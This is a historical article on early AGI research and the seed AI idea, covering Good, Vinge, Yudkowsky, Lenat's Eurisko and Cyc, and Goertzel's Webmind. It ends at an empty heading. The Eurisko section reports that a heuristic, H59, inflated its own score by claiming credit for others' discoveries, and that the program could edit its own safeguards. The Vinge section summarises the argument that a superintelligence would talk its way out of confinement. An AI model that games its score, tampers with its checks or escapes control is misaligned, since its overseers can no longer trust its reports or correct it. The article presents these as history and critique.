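# The early-2000s revival of artificial general intelligence research and the seed AI debate

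## What "general" and "self-improving" AI meant around 2000

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can learn and solve many kinds of problems, including kinds its makers did not foresee. The founders of AI research had this aim in the 1950s, but by the 1990s most of their successors had dropped it as a working goal and were writing programs for single tasks. Between about 1997 and 2008, a few companies, institutes and university groups returned to it, many of them small and most outside the mainstream of computer science. Some of the people involved also believed that nobody would have to write a complete thinking machine by hand, because a small team could write a modest program, which they called a seed AI, that would improve its own design until it passed human ability.

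### The original aim and the retreat from it

The field took its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. Self-improvement was one of seven topics, but they wrote only that a truly intelligent machine would probably do it, that a few schemes existed, and that the question deserved study. Two of their opinions came up again in the arguments of the 2000s. They thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs rather than a lack of computing power,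 and they expected a carefully selected group to make a significant advance in one summer.

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw developed from 1957, was named for the wider ambition. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) traced its central method, means-ends analysis, to the transcript of one person thinking aloud while working on logic problems. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, searches memory for an operation that reduces differences of that kind, applies it, and repeats the process. If something blocks the operation, the solver makes removing the obstacle a subgoal.

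The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that GPS could solve, illustrates the method. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, and the player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The most important difference is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. It can't be moved while smaller discs lie on top of it, so clearing them away becomes the next goal. The same reasoning applies to the largest of those.

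Simon declared that "there are now in the world machines that think", a line quoted at the start of *GPS*, a later textbook chapter on the program. But only the method of GPS was general. For each new domain, people had to supply a representation of the problem, the permitted operations, and a list of which operations reduce which differences. *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, from the University of Texas, calls this list a table of connections. Anyone can write such a table for a puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi, but nobody could write one for choosing a birthday present.

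Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) argued in *Artificial General Intelligence* that the puzzles GPS solved were not really general problems, since the program did no learning. That is a little too harsh, because Simon recalled schemes by which GPS could build operations from a few primitive ones and learn which of them suited which difference. But he also described a structural fault: GPS tended to go deeper and deeper into subgoals, and its top levels had no way to take back control. Search also has a more basic problem, combinatorial explosion. With ten choices at each step, ten steps give ten billion paths.

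In 1974, after criticism from the mathematician James Lighthill in Britain and pressure from Congress in the United States, both governments stopped funding undirected AI research. Funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from human specialists. An early model was MYCIN, a Stanford program that identified bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. The Japanese government's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan begun in 1982, was much more ambitious. It aimed to build highly parallel computers for logical inference, and programs for them that could converse, translate and interpret pictures. Its engineers built the parallel machines but not the programs that would have made them intelligent, and ordinary commercial computers meanwhile became fast enough to make the special hardware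 hard to justify.

Goertzel and Pennachin blamed the failure on a pure engineering approach with no underlying theory of mind. They thought other researchers had wrongly concluded that putting all the pieces of a mind together is a bad idea, when the lesson was that doing so requires a sound conceptual basis. They had their own design of that kind to defend. One failed project is also not enough evidence to tell whether their explanation is right or whether logical inference was the wrong foundation, however good the theory built on it.

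An AI winter, a period when funding for AI and belief in it collapse, began in the late 1980s. Expert systems had grown into a billion-dollar industry, but they were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. Investors lost enthusiasm, the press turned critical, and companies avoided the term "AI", so much of the research continued under other names. Scientists who needed grants in those years had good reason to choose narrow tasks, because they could measure their progress. A team working on speech recognition, for example, could show within the life of a grant that its error rate had fallen, but there was no comparable measure of progress towards general intelligence.

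Many researchers had already turned to special-purpose work for technical reasons before the AI winter, and the lack of money reinforced that choice. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction by a researcher who had stayed with the original goal, dated the turn to the 1970s and 1980s and attributed it partly to the difficulty of the problem. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010), a history by a researcher with fifty years in the field, likewise discussed the winter alongside problems of scale such as the combinatorial explosion.

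### Four terms

Narrow AI is AI for one kind of task. A spam filter, for example, may sort mail almost perfectly, but it will never learn to plan a holiday because its makers designed it to learn only from the features of messages.

Goertzel and Pennachin held that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was built. It should also have some understanding of itself and some control over its own activity. A new office worker shows this kind of generality by learning the filing system in the first week and the tax rules a month later, without being redesigned. Around 2000, people spoke of "strong AI", "human-level AI" or "real AI", and the label "AGI" spread only during the following decade.

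Researchers used "general" in several senses, none of which required a system to be able to do everything. Wang took it to mean that a system has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience. Others set the standard at all the problems that humans can solve, or that any computer could solve in principle. A project might do well by one of these standards and look hopeless by another, which is one reason its supporters and critics so often misunderstood each other.

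A seed AI is an AI built to understand, modify and repeatedly improve its own design, starting from below human level. No product on sale in 2000 did anything like this. A spelling checker that did would read its own code, work out why it had missed an error, write itself a better search routine, and then use the improved version to look for the next fault.

A seed AI would go through recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes the system better at finding the next. Learning to read works this way for a child, who can then learn from books, including books about how to study. Ordinary machine learning mostly improves how well a system does a task, without improving how it learns. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s, for example, played better with practice, but its learning procedure stayed as Samuel had written it.

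### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument that a self-improving machine would leave humanity behind is older than the term "seed AI". Its best-known statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who made it and should be able to design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same, producing what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that humans need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

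Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not by itself establish that an intelligence explosion would follow. For that, each better designer must also produce a still better machine, and the gains must not shrink as the design problems get harder. Good gave no argument that these conditions would hold and simply called the explosion unquestionable.

Good answered two smaller objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought this overlooked the intelligence explosion. If engineers could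 build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He was assuming that going from average to superhuman ability is a small, inexpensive step, and much of the later debate centered on that assumption.

Good offered no blueprint for the first machine, but he did describe some of its features. It would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel and perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. It would learn from reward and punishment, as a child does, and it would need to be very good at ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain would cost about $100 billion. Good measured more realistic budgets in "keynes", after an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion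 to the world, and he doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of that, about £100 million. He thought close teamwork between people and computers might produce feats impressive enough by 1980 to attract large grants. On this basis, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### Vinge's Singularity

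Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea a new name and a new date in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Computing power had risen steadily for decades, and Vinge concluded, largely from that trend, that greater-than-human intelligence would appear within thirty years. To tie the prediction to fixed dates, he added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

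Vinge described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain itself. The first three depend heavily on better hardware. Whichever came first, the greater intelligence would then speed up technical progress and create more intelligent successors, each arriving sooner than the last.

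For this step Vinge relied on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by whether animals with it live or die. Humans can simulate the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Vinge called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future stop working at that point.

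Vinge was more open than Good about what might prevent a runaway. Machines might be unable to have minds at all, as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued, or the brain might be a far more powerful computer than it seems. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants put hardware equal to the brain ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than biologists generally believed. If the minority was right, the machines of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design, and there would be no runaway. Software worried him less, but he expected many false starts, so he placed thinking machines some time after computers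 had clearly overtaken the brain in raw power.

Good and Vinge disagreed about control. Good had made docility a condition without pursuing the question further, while Vinge denied that such a machine would be anyone's tool. He argued that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out of confinement, and that rules strict enough to make it safe would leave it weaker than rivals without them. He also argued that governments could not forbid the work, because each advance in automation gave too great an advantage to whoever made it first.

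### The field in 2000, and two mailing lists

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It searched about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Expert systems had survived the AI winter as unglamorous business software for jobs such as configuring equipment and checking loan applications. The liveliest research was in statistical learning, where programs estimate probabilities from large collections of examples instead of following rules written by hand. It was already improving speech recognition and mail filtering. A few broad efforts from earlier decades continued, including Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database of logical statements, and Soar, a program that Newell's followers were developing to embody a single theory of human thought. Goertzel and Pennachin judged that both had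 drifted away from general intelligence. They opened their book with a complaint by Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, from an interview published in 2000, that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

People who found this state of affairs intolerable often met by email. The Extropians list served a movement with roots in California that hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human lifespan and intelligence. Its subscribers argued about nanotechnology, freezing the dead and Vinge's Singularity. One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then twenty. In *Re: AI*, a message to the list on 24 November, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI". He described a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more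 intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it exhausts the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology, which would let it quickly build whatever it needed.

This filled a gap that Good and Vinge had left. Good's explosion starts from a machine already smarter than every human, and Vinge's from a trend in hardware, so neither man showed a programmer what to write first. Yudkowsky's loop could start from something much weaker, so it was, at least in theory, within reach of a few people with little money. He did not explain in the message how a program would come to understand its own code, which is the hard part. He was also more cheerful than in his later writing. When a correspondent scoffed at talk of a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis, Yudkowsky answered that he was certainly not worried about that.

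Around 2000 he opened a second list, SL4, for people who already took such prospects seriously. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale for ranking ideas about the future by how much they startle newcomers. Contributors to both lists got fast criticism from programmers and scientists, but they could post ideas without a referee's approval or a working program. The companies and institutes of the next few years had to build the programs. Their records bear on whether anyone could build general intelligence directly, without waiting for the narrow fields to add up to it, and whether a small team could do it by building a program that improves itself.

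## Eurisko, the 1980s program that rewrote its own rules

Yudkowsky believed that a first, weak seed AI already existed. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he called the program Eurisko the best existing example of one, "or, for that matter, of any AI". Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had written Eurisko around 1980 to discover new concepts and new rules for discovering them. Yudkowsky counted an AI as promising if it had done at least one thing that no human had done, and he thought Eurisko had managed this in both game-playing and chip design. He had to rely on Lenat's descriptions because Lenat had not released the source code. Yudkowsky wrote that a thousand programmers would be playing with Eurisko if Lenat had released it.

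Surprising results alone do not make a program a seed AI, but Lenat's papers also contain much evidence on whether Eurisko's changes to itself made its next changes better.

### AM and the discovery of numbers

Eurisko grew out of AM, short for "Automated Mathematician", which Lenat wrote for his doctorate in 1976. AM started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and searched for new ones. It stored each concept as a frame, a data structure with slots for the concept's definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth. The definition was a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept.

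AM also kept an agenda, a list of tasks such as finding examples of a concept, ranked by the reasons for doing them. It took the top task and applied whichever of its 243 heuristics were relevant. A heuristic is a rule of thumb with a condition and an action. Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*. One of AM's heuristics was to generalise any concept that turned out to have very few examples.

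After partly rebuilding both programs at MIT, Haase (1987) retraced AM's best-known discoveries in *Discovery Systems*. Lenat had supplied a test for whether two lists are equal, and AM loosened it into a test for whether they are the same size. A heuristic named CANONIZE then searched for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size identical. It found one by replacing every element with the symbol T, so that three Ts stood for any list of three things. Lenat recognised that these lists represented numbers and named them "Numbers".

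AM then defined addition and multiplication. It found that some, but not most, factorisations of numbers are pairs, and following this up led it to the prime numbers. When it restricted addition to primes, the sums were the even numbers, so it produced Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known all of this for centuries, but nobody had put it into the program.

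Then AM ran out of worthwhile tasks. It could invent concepts but not heuristics, and the heuristics Lenat had written for sets were less useful in the new fields AM had reached. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. If so, the number of discoveries roughly equals the number of heuristics, and a program that can't add to its few hundred heuristics will stop after a few hundred discoveries.

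### How one heuristic changed another

Lenat's remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as it would any other subject. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the new program stored heuristics as frames, just like its other concepts, so one heuristic could inspect, copy and alter another. Each broad topic, such as games or number theory, had its own agenda of tasks. Eurisko chose a topic, then a task, then the heuristics to apply, and afterwards recorded the time taken and the results.

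Lenat described how Eurisko tried to generalise a heuristic labelled H12. Eurisko had used H12 many times, which triggered a second heuristic: if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it. This put a new task on an agenda. When Eurisko reached the task, it used a third heuristic to make a copy of H12 in which the several conditions of the preliminary test for relevance were joined by OR instead of AND. The copy passed its preliminary test far more often than H12 did, but it was truly relevant no more often, and the test ran no faster.

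Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another prohibited generalising the preliminary test at all, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Since most of these were probably too sweeping, Eurisko followed each only some of the time and kept records of the results. The first and a variant of the second survived. This was self-improvement of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, since the program had become slightly better at changing itself, though it had only learned to avoid one kind of bad edit.

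### The fleets and the chips

Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game with an annual American tournament in fleet design. Each entrant had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about fifty adjustable features, and a fleet could have up to a hundred ships, so nobody could check every possible design. Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the game, along with a respectable fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko varied the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

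Most entrants in 1981 entered fleets of about twenty large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy sank about fifteen of these ships and lost five of its own in the first exchange of fire. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. Eurisko's fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

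Eurisko had won by finding loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless, but Eurisko's new fleet won again. A general heuristic from the first year, that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not quite at it, helped Eurisko design an almost defenceless ship that filled a key role in the new fleet. This is the best evidence that something the program had learned made its later discoveries easier, although the two years' problems were closely related.

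During the program's 1,300-hour run, Lenat went through the results after every twelve hours or so of machine time, about a hundred times in all. He deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and the program 40 percent, though he said that the program had come up with all the innovative designs and that neither could have won alone. The split was his impression, and he reported no run without his selections for comparison.

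The chip work used about ten times as much computing. Eurisko combined regions of metal and semiconductor into three-dimensional circuits, worked out what each would do, and kept the useful ones, about one in every 500 plausible candidates. It soon reinvented standard parts such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, decided that the program was working at too fine a level of detail and had it work with the paths of current instead. Using a heuristic that favoured symmetry, Eurisko then designed a small device that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time. Lenat gave no percentages for this project, but Gibbons had chosen the level of description and was also responsible for finding ways to build the program's designs.

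### Changes that backfired

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of a possible 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what it did so well. They monitored it and found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Researchers now call this reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the work the score was meant to measure.

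Eurisko's heuristics had access to all of its code, so they could alter any safeguard written into it. Lenat eventually put a small body of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. One new heuristic recommended deleting all machine-made heuristics. Luckily, that heuristic was itself machine-made and was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

Eurisko did worst at rewriting its own code, the task that matters most for a seed AI. Lenat had stored the program's control procedure, which decides what to do next, in editable frames so that Eurisko could improve it, but he reported that its attempts "always resulted in bugs". Its edits to its ordinary Lisp code occasionally made it faster, but many were errors. Lenat explained that a large program is carefully engineered, with thousands of interdependent parts, so a random change is much more likely to break it than to improve it.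 Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that source code was the natural domain of AI, its "ancestral savannah". That may be true of a program that understands what its code is for, but Eurisko had very little such understanding.

### Why AM worked, and why it stopped

Other researchers had trouble judging these results because they could not reproduce them. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's first program, AM, to illustrate a general fault in AI research: people built impressive programs without stating clearly what made them work. In the paper's opening, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, they complained that the written theory behind such a program may not match the program in detail. AM's published rules were vague. One rated a type of conjecture as interesting if it was "frequently used", without saying how often.

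Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), conceded part of this, agreeing that the thesis had not explained how AM computed notions such as "not very often" and that Lenat should have made the code available. Their main reply was a new explanation of AM's success, which Lenat had also given in his Eurisko paper. AM made its discoveries by altering short pieces of Lisp, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that the altered pieces often meant something. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of "a set of sets" gives "a list of lists", which is also a good concept. As AM's definitions grew from two lines to half a page, fewer of its alterations made sense.

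Heuristics were harder still, because some ran to more than a page of code and almost any change made them meaningless. Lenat spent much of the six years after AM breaking them up into dozens of specialised slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Useful changes then became common again. The explanation is convincing, but it also supports Ritchie and Hanna's complaint. If much of AM's power came from the notation, readers who had only the published heuristics did not know why it worked. Eurisko also deserves less of the credit, because a person had devised most of the notation that made its edits succeed. Eurisko did add about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics.

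Haase also found that CANONIZE could not build on its own results. The process can continue only if a program can use the concepts it produces as raw material for more concepts. CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple patterns in lists, and the numbers it created had none of them, so it worked only once.

Even with the better notation, Eurisko found few valuable heuristics. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, of which eleven were valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Recursive self-improvement would require later heuristics to come faster than earlier ones, but Lenat gave no figures on whether they did.

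Outsiders could have measured this if they had had the program. Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. Lenat later said he had kept no copy of either program. He died on 31 August 2023. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, written that November by the programmer White_Flame, describes how both were found. A search for file names printed in Lenat's thesis had led to a public archive of Stanford's old computers, where a password had protected his files until his death.

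The code is dense and has few comments, but White_Flame thought it might be complete. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on a revived form of Lenat's Lisp system with almost no changes to the original. So Eurisko was a real, working program, which people had some reason to doubt because of the secrecy around it. The recovered files may still differ from the version that designed the fleets. A former colleague recalled that Lenat worked for years on a continuously updated memory image at Xerox, which has almost certainly disappeared. The files also don't contain Lenat's daily judgments about which heuristics to keep.

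### Cyc

Lenat concluded that his programs stopped producing new ideas because they had too little knowledge. Eurisko could draw only on the few subjects Lenat had typed in, whereas a person stuck on a problem can borrow ideas from cooking, traffic or family quarrels. Wolfram (2023) writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat believed Eurisko could reason as humans do if it had the knowledge humans have. In 1984 he began to supply that knowledge by hand. The project, Cyc, started at MCC, a Texas research consortium that American industry and government had set up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

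Cyc's staff wrote down, as statements in formal logic, the common knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out. Lenat (1995) gave examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. He expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments. The plan was still for a machine to take over its own learning, but it would now start with an enormous amount of knowledge.

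Lenat kept raising his estimate of how many rules would capture common sense, from one million to two million and then four. In WIRED's *CYC-O*, an interview from the 1990s, he said he had underestimated how ambiguous humans are, and that another 20 to 40 million items of general knowledge would have to be added over the next decade. By 1995, 100 person-years of work had produced about a million handwritten statements, as Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995). Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) gives final totals of about 30 million statements, $200 million and 2,000 person-years.

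Cyc never began to educate itself as Lenat had predicted, but it did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a new company, Lucid, that was selling the technology and had used it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. But Liu found that all the known commercial uses relied on standard methods that other companies also offered, and that Cyc had never been entered in public benchmarks. Wolfram, who knew Lenat for four decades, repeatedly asked to try the system but never got access. Lenat eventually told him he was worried that Wolfram would think it was bogus.

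Others have been kinder. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, said in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques from the project, including ways to represent context and to reason on a large scale, have touched most people's lives. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credited Lenat as the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work.

Lenat was right that a general intelligence needs a vast amount of everyday knowledge, but people did not have to type it in. Large language models have learned much of it from ordinary text, without the handwritten logic that he thought a machine would need before it could learn by reading. Wolfram suspected that such models could now generate many of the statements in Cyc. In one of his last papers, Lenat proposed combining Cyc with language models, so that its explicit reasoning could make them more trustworthy.

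## Webmind and Novamente, a venture-funded attempt at a thinking machine

Ben Goertzel was looking for money to build a program that would learn common sense from experience, while Lenat's staff were typing it into Cyc. Goertzel had taught and done research in mathematics, psychology and computer science at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia. He believed other AI projects had reached dead ends because they built the parts of a mind separately, and he wanted to build all the parts to work together. His company, Intelligenesis, later renamed Webmind Inc., raised about $20 million from 1998, grew to about 130 staff and closed on 2 April 2001.

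### Who paid for it

A week after the closure, Goertzel (2001) told the story of the company's finances in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*. In late 1996 Lisa Pazer, who had left a job as a Wall Street analyst to raise her children and write fiction, came across Goertzel's fiction on the Web. She also found an article about the "global brain", an intelligence he expected to emerge from the world's linked computers. He thought a program that could read the whole Internet, understand much of it and post new information would make this happen sooner.

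Pazer had a more immediate use for such a program. On Wall Street, analysts who studied numbers had worked in separate rooms from those who studied the news, and she asked whether software could combine the two kinds of analysis. Goertzel told her this would be easy compared with human-level intelligence. They decided to sell market predictions to pay for the thinking machine.

Pazer's family put up the seed money in early 1998, enough for a few months. Then Tom Petzinger, a columnist at the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote about the company, and some of his wealthier readers sent enough money to keep it going for another half-year. When that ran out, the friend who had introduced Goertzel to Petzinger lent a substantial sum. In early 1999 a small venture capital firm in Chicago invested; one of its partners was a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law. More than once, money reached the bank only a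 couple of hours before the payroll cheques went out.

A partner in the Chicago firm recommended the company to others as the best "cocktail party investment" they would ever see, because they would be rich if it succeeded and could tell people about an interesting swindle if it failed. Goertzel thought a few of the early investors understood the project and the rest were backing clever people during an Internet boom.

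The most important backer was Andy Siciliano, who had made a fortune trading derivatives. He had run foreign exchange at the Swiss bank UBS, where his group lost hundreds of millions of dollars when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998. The bank encouraged him to retire. Bored after six months, he joined Intelligenesis as chief executive in April 1999, invested his own money, and later brought in friends and an Asian financier. When Intelligenesis (1999) announced his appointment, the company had more than 50 staff and planned to release version 1.0 of its Webmind software by the end of the year.

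Much of the later growth was in Brazil. Cassio Pennachin, a 21-year-old student in Belo Horizonte, had answered an online job advertisement in 1998 and offered to work free for a month. He proved to be a good manager as well as a good engineer, and at the company's peak 60 of its 130 staff worked in his office. About 45 people across the company worked on the thinking machine itself.

### A mind made of agents

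Goertzel had already published four academic books on what he called the psynet model, a theory of the mind as a network of small, interacting agents. *Webmind* (Goertzel, 2001), an overview of the software, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. In the psynet model, each agent looks for patterns in the world or in other agents and creates new agents to record what it finds. Agents pass attention to related agents, and the system deletes the least useful ones. Groups of agents that keep re-creating one another form lasting thoughts and feelings. Some agents look for patterns in the mind as a whole, and these make up its sense of self.

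In this view, a mind must forget, because no real system has room for every pattern it could record. It may keep the generalisation that birds fly and discard the sightings that led to it. If it later needs to know whether birds can fall, and has no memory of one falling, it has to reason from two generalisations, that birds fly and that flying objects can fall.

The psynet model was too general to specify a program. In *Digital Intuition*, a book-length description of the design, Goertzel conceded that the model was compatible with a vast number of possible AI systems. This also makes it hard to test, since the failure of one program would be only weak evidence against it. Goertzel wrote a small prototype in 1994, but it did little except use up the computer's memory.

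Goertzel had considered special hardware and tried two supercomputers, as he recalled in *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript written with his father. The processors of a Cray in Nevada all had to perform the same operation at the same time, which suited mathematics better than many independent agents. The processors of the Connection Machine, which he used from Australia, could work independently, but it was awkward to program and not much faster than a network of good workstations. By the mid-1990s ordinary PCs were catching up, so he settled on networks of them and on Java, a programming language designed for use across different machines.

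The first Webmind was a network of nodes, which could stand for concepts, and links, which recorded relations such as similarity. Other agents, called wanderers, moved around the network and added links. In 1998 the team concluded that this general mechanism was not enough, and that Webmind needed something like the specialised wiring for language, vision and so on that a human brain has at birth. They divided it into modules, including ones for reasoning, language and evolutionary learning, and one called "psyche" for feelings, goals and motivation. The reasoning module drew heavily on a logic designed by Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee.

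The modules shared the same network, so each could use what the others produced. A design like this, which combines several methods over one shared memory, is called integrative. If Webmind was reading the news, for example, a process modelled loosely on neural networks might find an association between droughts and wheat. The reasoning module could then look for an explanation of the link, while evolutionary learning combined existing concepts into new ones for the reasoning module to assess.

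Goertzel defended this design by arguing that the best method for one mental ability in isolation is often different from the best method inside a whole mind. If he was right, progress in narrow AI would not add up to general intelligence, because engineers would have to rebuild each part before it could work with the rest. The argument also meant that his own company could test the modules convincingly only by running them together, which the team could not do until it had written nearly all of them.

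### Plans for a baby

The developers had the most trouble with language. At first they tried to have Webmind learn it by finding patterns in texts. This worked poorly, so they turned to databases of grammatical rules compiled by linguists. Large language models have since learned language from text alone, using different methods and far more data and computing, but that was not feasible in 2000. Goertzel also didn't want to rely on handwritten rules that the program could not revise. He concluded that the program would have to learn language as children do, by interacting with people in a shared world.

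*Artificial IQ* (Sherwood, 2000), a local newspaper article, compared the work to raising a child. Karin Verspoor, who directed the language engineering, said she was trying to give the program the tools for thought without telling it what to think. Goertzel used the same comparison with investors. According to Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, he had fifteen minutes at the Waldorf-Astoria in New York to explain the project to Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief research strategist. Myhrvold asked whether the program knew what it was, and Goertzel answered that it was still a baby.

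The developers designed an interface for teaching this "Baby Webmind". It had a chat window, buttons for reward and punishment, a way for the teacher to enter emotions, and a display of the program's feelings. The program's world consisted of computer files, which it could perceive and manipulate through several dozen basic operations. It was supposed to understand moving to a new house by analogy with moving a file between directories. Goertzel thought it would understand eating by analogy with taking in a text and breaking it into parts.

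Its main goal was to be happy, and a node tracked how happy it was. The value would rise when its teachers were happy, when it discovered something interesting, or when someone pressed the reward button. Goertzel planned to adjust the definition of happiness by hand as the program matured. A capable learner might have found ways to raise the value without pleasing its teachers or discovering anything, as Eurisko's heuristic H59 had inflated its own score. The developers never got far enough with the teaching to find out whether this would happen.

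### Version 0.5

By mid-1999 the original core of the program could no longer support all the modules, and Pennachin's team spent the following autumn and winter rewriting it. At the start of 2001 the company completed version 0.5, the first to run all the modules together across many machines. It had over 750,000 lines of Java and could hold millions of nodes and billions of links, but it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to start teaching it seriously.

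The second problem was that Webmind had hundreds of parameters, the numbers that controlled how its processes behaved. One controlled how speculative an inference could be, and others controlled how loosely the program associated ideas. The parameters also affected one another, so looser associations might require stricter reasoning. The developers could find good values only by experiment. Even for ten parameters with two possible settings each, trying every combination takes 1,024 runs, or about six weeks if each run takes an hour. Webmind's slowness therefore prevented the experiments that might have shown whether the design worked.

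Memory was part of the trouble. In a message to the SL4 mailing list that April, Goertzel explained that a Java program needed about four times as much memory as a similar one in C++, and that no Java process could use more than about 1.2 gigabytes. A network that would fill one gigabyte in C++ would need four in Java, so the team would have to split it into at least four processes. Spreading the program over several machines made it five to ten times slower, mainly because Java took so long to pack and unpack the data the machines exchanged.

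Goertzel put the further advantage of highly optimised code in C, an older and leaner language, at less than a factor of ten. Multiplied together, the two factors come to less than a hundred, which doesn't account for all of the slowness, because Webmind was hundreds of times too slow. Java also handled billions of small objects badly, and the system's design was partly responsible. Goertzel acknowledged that his team had written the system for extreme generality so that they could try out many kinds of AI process.

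One of the Brazilian engineers then rewrote the most important parts of the program's thinking in about 5,000 lines of C. The new version ran without the distributed system, so the developers could change a setting and quickly see the result. Goertzel said it had taken years to learn which 5,000 lines to write, and the small program made him newly optimistic about how fast the rest would go.

### What the products showed

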